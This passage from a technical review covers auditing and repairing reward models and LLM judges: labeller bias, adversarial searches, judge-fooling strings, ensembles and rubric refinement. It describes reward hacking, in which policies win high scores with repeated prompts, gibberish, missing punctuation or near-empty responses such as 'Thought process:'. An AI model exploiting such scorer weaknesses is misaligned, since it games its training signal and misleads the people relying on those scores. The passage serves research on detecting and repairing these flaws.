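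The second scorer should differ from the first in both its training data and the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues found that differences between the probabilities two language models assign to words can serve as reward scores, and that these scores show the same value biases as the finished reward models. Two reward models built on the same language model may therefore agree because of a bias they inherited from it rather than learned from people. Even different models can agree on a biased answer, as the four in the "AI" keyword experiment did.

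### When labellers share the scorer's bias

Every audit depends on its labels, and labellers can make the same mistakes as the reward model. Revel and colleagues compared an LLM labeller's choices with a dataset's human labels. When the reward model ranked a pair as people did, both before and after training on that dataset, the labeller agreed with people 86% of the time. When the reward model ranked a pair the other way both times, the labeller agreed with people only 34% of the time. The labeller and the reward model had trained separately, but they often disagreed with people about the same answers. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, since the researchers also found many ambiguous pairs. Either way, the LLM labeller would have missed many of the disagreements that an audit is meant to find. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* acknowledges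 the same weakness in its evaluation, which relies on LLM judges.

A useless reward model can look helpful if labellers share its bias. Suppose that half of the top answers and half of all answers are right, so the true top-score excess is zero. Labellers accept every right answer, but they also accept 10% of wrong answers overall and 30% of the wrong top answers, which look polished. They would mark 65% of the top answers and 55% of all answers as right, for an apparent excess of +10 points. Adding more labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not remove the bias.

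The best checks don't depend on anyone's impression, such as running the program, looking up the cited source or comparing the result with an answer key. If checking every answer this way is impractical, checking random samples of the top answers and of the others shows whether the labellers make more mistakes on one group. Labellers can judge code without the surrounding explanation. They can read chat answers as plain text and check each factual claim before giving an overall rating. People with relevant expertise are better suited to this judging than another LLM judge, particularly one from the same family as the reward model.

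Auditors can also measure how much the labellers miss by adding answers with known faults, written to look as polished as the real top answers. If labellers catch only half of these and find no faults in 300 real top answers, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 2%, compared with 1% if they caught every fault. This assumes the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones, so they should include the kinds of failure that tests or experts have already found in the policy's answers.

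## Do repairs change what scores highest?

If an audit finds bad answers at the top of the ranking, the developer can retrain the reward model, combine it with others, or keep it and select less aggressively. Papers on these repairs usually report better average quality or slower over-optimisation. Few describe the answers that score highest afterwards, so it is often unclear whether a repair removed the flaw or replaced it with a different one.

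### Training on the failures a search finds

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly, then used those answers as training data. They had no human raters in this loop, so they relied on a second reward model to tell them which answers were bad. If the target reward model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the searching policy earns

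$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the second reward model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 31. An answer that scores 4 and 2 earns −16, although the target likes it more.

The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B to answers with no punctuation. Human raters judged the higher-scoring answer to be worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, compared with 18% to 24% for a policy that had trained for three times too long.

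To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, the same search stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The repair therefore mostly delays over-optimisation, and it triples the computation required.

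The repaired reward models were the paper's own, with 8 billion parameters, while the printed examples of failures come from the three larger public ones. The paper doesn't compare top-scoring answers before and after the repair. The search also can't find a flaw that both reward models share. If the answer that scored 4 and 2 were nonsense, the search would still avoid it.

### A repaired judge meets a new search

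Zhao and colleagues repaired the kind of LLM judge that had accepted "Thought process:" as a solution. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. These sentences mostly restate the task, as in "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They then trained a judge on all 180,000 examples.

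The 7-billion-parameter version of their judge accepted the ten near-empty responses from their original tests 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the Qwen2.5 model it started from. None of the ten was in the training data. The other team's judge, which started from the same model and never saw the 20,000 extra examples, accepted them only 1.1% of the time, so most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training or from the stricter instructions that both trained judges received.

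In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later tested both judges on new inputs. They searched other models for short, natural-looking strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer, and counted how often at least one string from a large pool succeeded.

| Test | Judge without the 20,000 examples | Judge with them |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten responses, average accepted | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Original ten responses, worst case | 11.5% | 2.9% |
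| New strings, AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New strings, general knowledge | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| New strings, GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| New strings, MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy on ordinary answers (VerifyBench) | 95.0% | 94.5% |

The extra examples helped against responses that resemble them but made almost no difference against the new strings. The test with the new strings is harsh, since a question counts as a failure if any one of them works. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of wrong solutions instead of using them alone, neither judge accepted any of the solutions.

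Their repair shows that variety matters more than quantity. They retrained a different judge, Omni-Judge, on strings from their search. Before the repair, it accepted wrong answers on about 30% of questions when tested with strings it had not seen. Training on a random sample of the strings left the rate at about 32%, while a sample balanced across nine types of string cut it to 10%. On 3,954 more strings from a fresh search after the repair, the rate was 12.3%. Bukharin and colleagues saw a similar limit with reward models. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, which they attribute to the examples being too similar.

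Li and colleagues also trained policies against a judge before and after repair. With the original judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. With the repaired judge, none of the 20 runs did. This is better evidence than a list of blocked strings, because the policies could have found new exploits. True accuracy rose less, from 15.4% with the original judge to 19.0% with the repaired one.

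### Combining several reward models

An older repair is to score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar{r} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold score never fell in best-of-N sampling, even with 12,500 samples and a quarter of the training labels wrong. Plain averaging still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

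These rules help only with errors that differ between the reward models. Suppose model $i$ gives an answer the score $q + b + e_i$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an independent error. Averaging over $k$ models divides the variance of the independent error by $k$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The lowest score is $q + b + \min e_i$, which also contains all of $b$. The disagreement penalty doesn't depend on $b$, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how far apart they are.

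A made-up example shows how caution can even make things worse. Five reward models that all overrate polish score two programs, with λ = 0.5:

| Program | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |
| Plain but right | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.0, 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.67 |

All three rules choose the wrong program, and the two cautious ones choose it by a wider margin, since the models agree about it.

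*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than just separate fine-tuning runs. But the policies' outputs still showed several kinds of reward hacking, because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias in that average.

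Disagreement between reward models also barely predicts the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that a weighted gap between two reward models' scores had a correlation of −0.70 with a gold score for answers from their adversarial search, but only −0.05 for answers from a normal policy. A penalty for disagreement can therefore catch extreme failures but add little except noise when choosing between normal answers.

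### Getting the best answers in the right order

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a repair should concentrate on how a reward model ranks the very best answers. They support this with a theorem about a policy that fully maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. It assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the original policy's answers, and that the reward model's only fault is to put them in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer at proxy rank $u$, the trained policy's expected quality is

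$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This is the same kind of average over proxy ranks as the best-of-N formula, but with exponential weights. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight. The KL divergence depends only on β, so for a given β, any two reward models move the policy equally far. Any difference in quality comes entirely from how they rank the answers.

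Zhang and colleagues simulated reward models that reverse part of the order of answers. The table applies their formula to four cases. Expected quality here is the chance that an answer beats a random one from the original policy, so 50% means no improvement.

| KL (nats) | Correct order | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed | All but the top 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% |
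| 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 55% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |

A reward model that ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly and the rest in reverse order performs almost perfectly at 2.9 nats, but slightly worse than no training at 0.65 nats. Reversing the top half instead produces the familiar rise and fall in performance.

Reversing the order of just the top 10% does little harm, because the policy ends up with answers around the 90th percentile, which are still good. These simulations only reorder good answers, whereas gibberish and broken programs are bad answers that belong far down the ranking but get the top scores. The formula also covers that case, and the losses would be much larger.

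### Rubrics refined on excellent answers

A reward model needs examples of the best answers to rank them correctly, but the policy rarely writes any. Taking them from a stronger model doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on a medical policy's own answers, the policy trained with it beat a stronger reference model, Qwen3-8B, 26.8% of the time. The win rate fell to 22.4% when they trained the reward model on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing.

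One method scores answers with a rubric. An LLM checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Excellent answers often tie, so the method gives GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers and asks it to add or rewrite criteria to separate them. It then repeats the process with the new rubric.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a patient's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

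The table gives the results for medical questions. HealthBench is a separate benchmark with criteria written by experts. The last two columns show how often, on a sample of training prompts, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. Ties count as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
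| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| The same, with pairs from 16 varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Excellent pairs helped more than good ones, mainly with strong answers, as the theory predicts. The results don't match the theory perfectly, because the rubric that produced the best policy was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the one above it, but that difference is small enough to be noise.

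In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Those trained on the refined rubrics also declined, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so a preference peculiar to GPT-4.1 could affect both, although the HealthBench scores make it unlikely that this explains everything. Zhang and colleagues sorted the new criteria into types, such as requests for evidence or for precise language, but did not sort the answers that scored highest under the new rubrics. Sorting those answers would have shown what the late decline consisted of.

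### Selecting less aggressively

A developer can also keep the same reward model and change how the system uses its scores. Gui and colleagues tested a cap on N. They applied it only if the top-score excess was negative on the labelled answers used to choose the cap, and otherwise kept N = 32. The cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points on the six failing combinations, all on Python exercises, and by 0.85 points over all 65 combinations.

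Soft selection, an alternative to the cap, draws an answer at random but favours high ranks. The probability of drawing an answer with rank $u$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. At λ = 0 all answers are equally likely, and at large λ the method becomes best-of-N. With λ also chosen from labelled data, soft selection also gained 9.2 points on the failing combinations, so there is no practical reason to prefer either method on quality.

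Much of the gain comes from ignoring the reward model. Four of the six gains were statistically clear after correction for the number of tests. For three of those reward models, the best N was 1, so the gain came from returning a random program. The same polished wrong programs still score highest, but the system stops choosing them. A reward model with a best N of 1 is a candidate for replacement.

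Both methods need labels, but Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, does not. It uses the shape of the scores to adjust between exponential weighting, with weights proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, and the more cautious linear weighting, with weights proportional to the score $r$. If two answers score 1.0 and 0.5, linear weighting makes the first twice as likely to be chosen as the second, while exponential weighting with λ = 0.1 makes it about 148 times as likely.

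The cautious rule limits the damage from an overrated answer, but it often passes over an answer that deserves its high score. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the shape of the scores was no better than chance at predicting which reward models would fail, so Best-of-Tails can also be cautious on the wrong prompts. If a few polished but wrong programs top an otherwise ordinary set of scores, the estimated tail is light and the method selects with too little caution. A developer with a small set of labelled answers could detect this mistake, and could also use the set to choose the cap directly.
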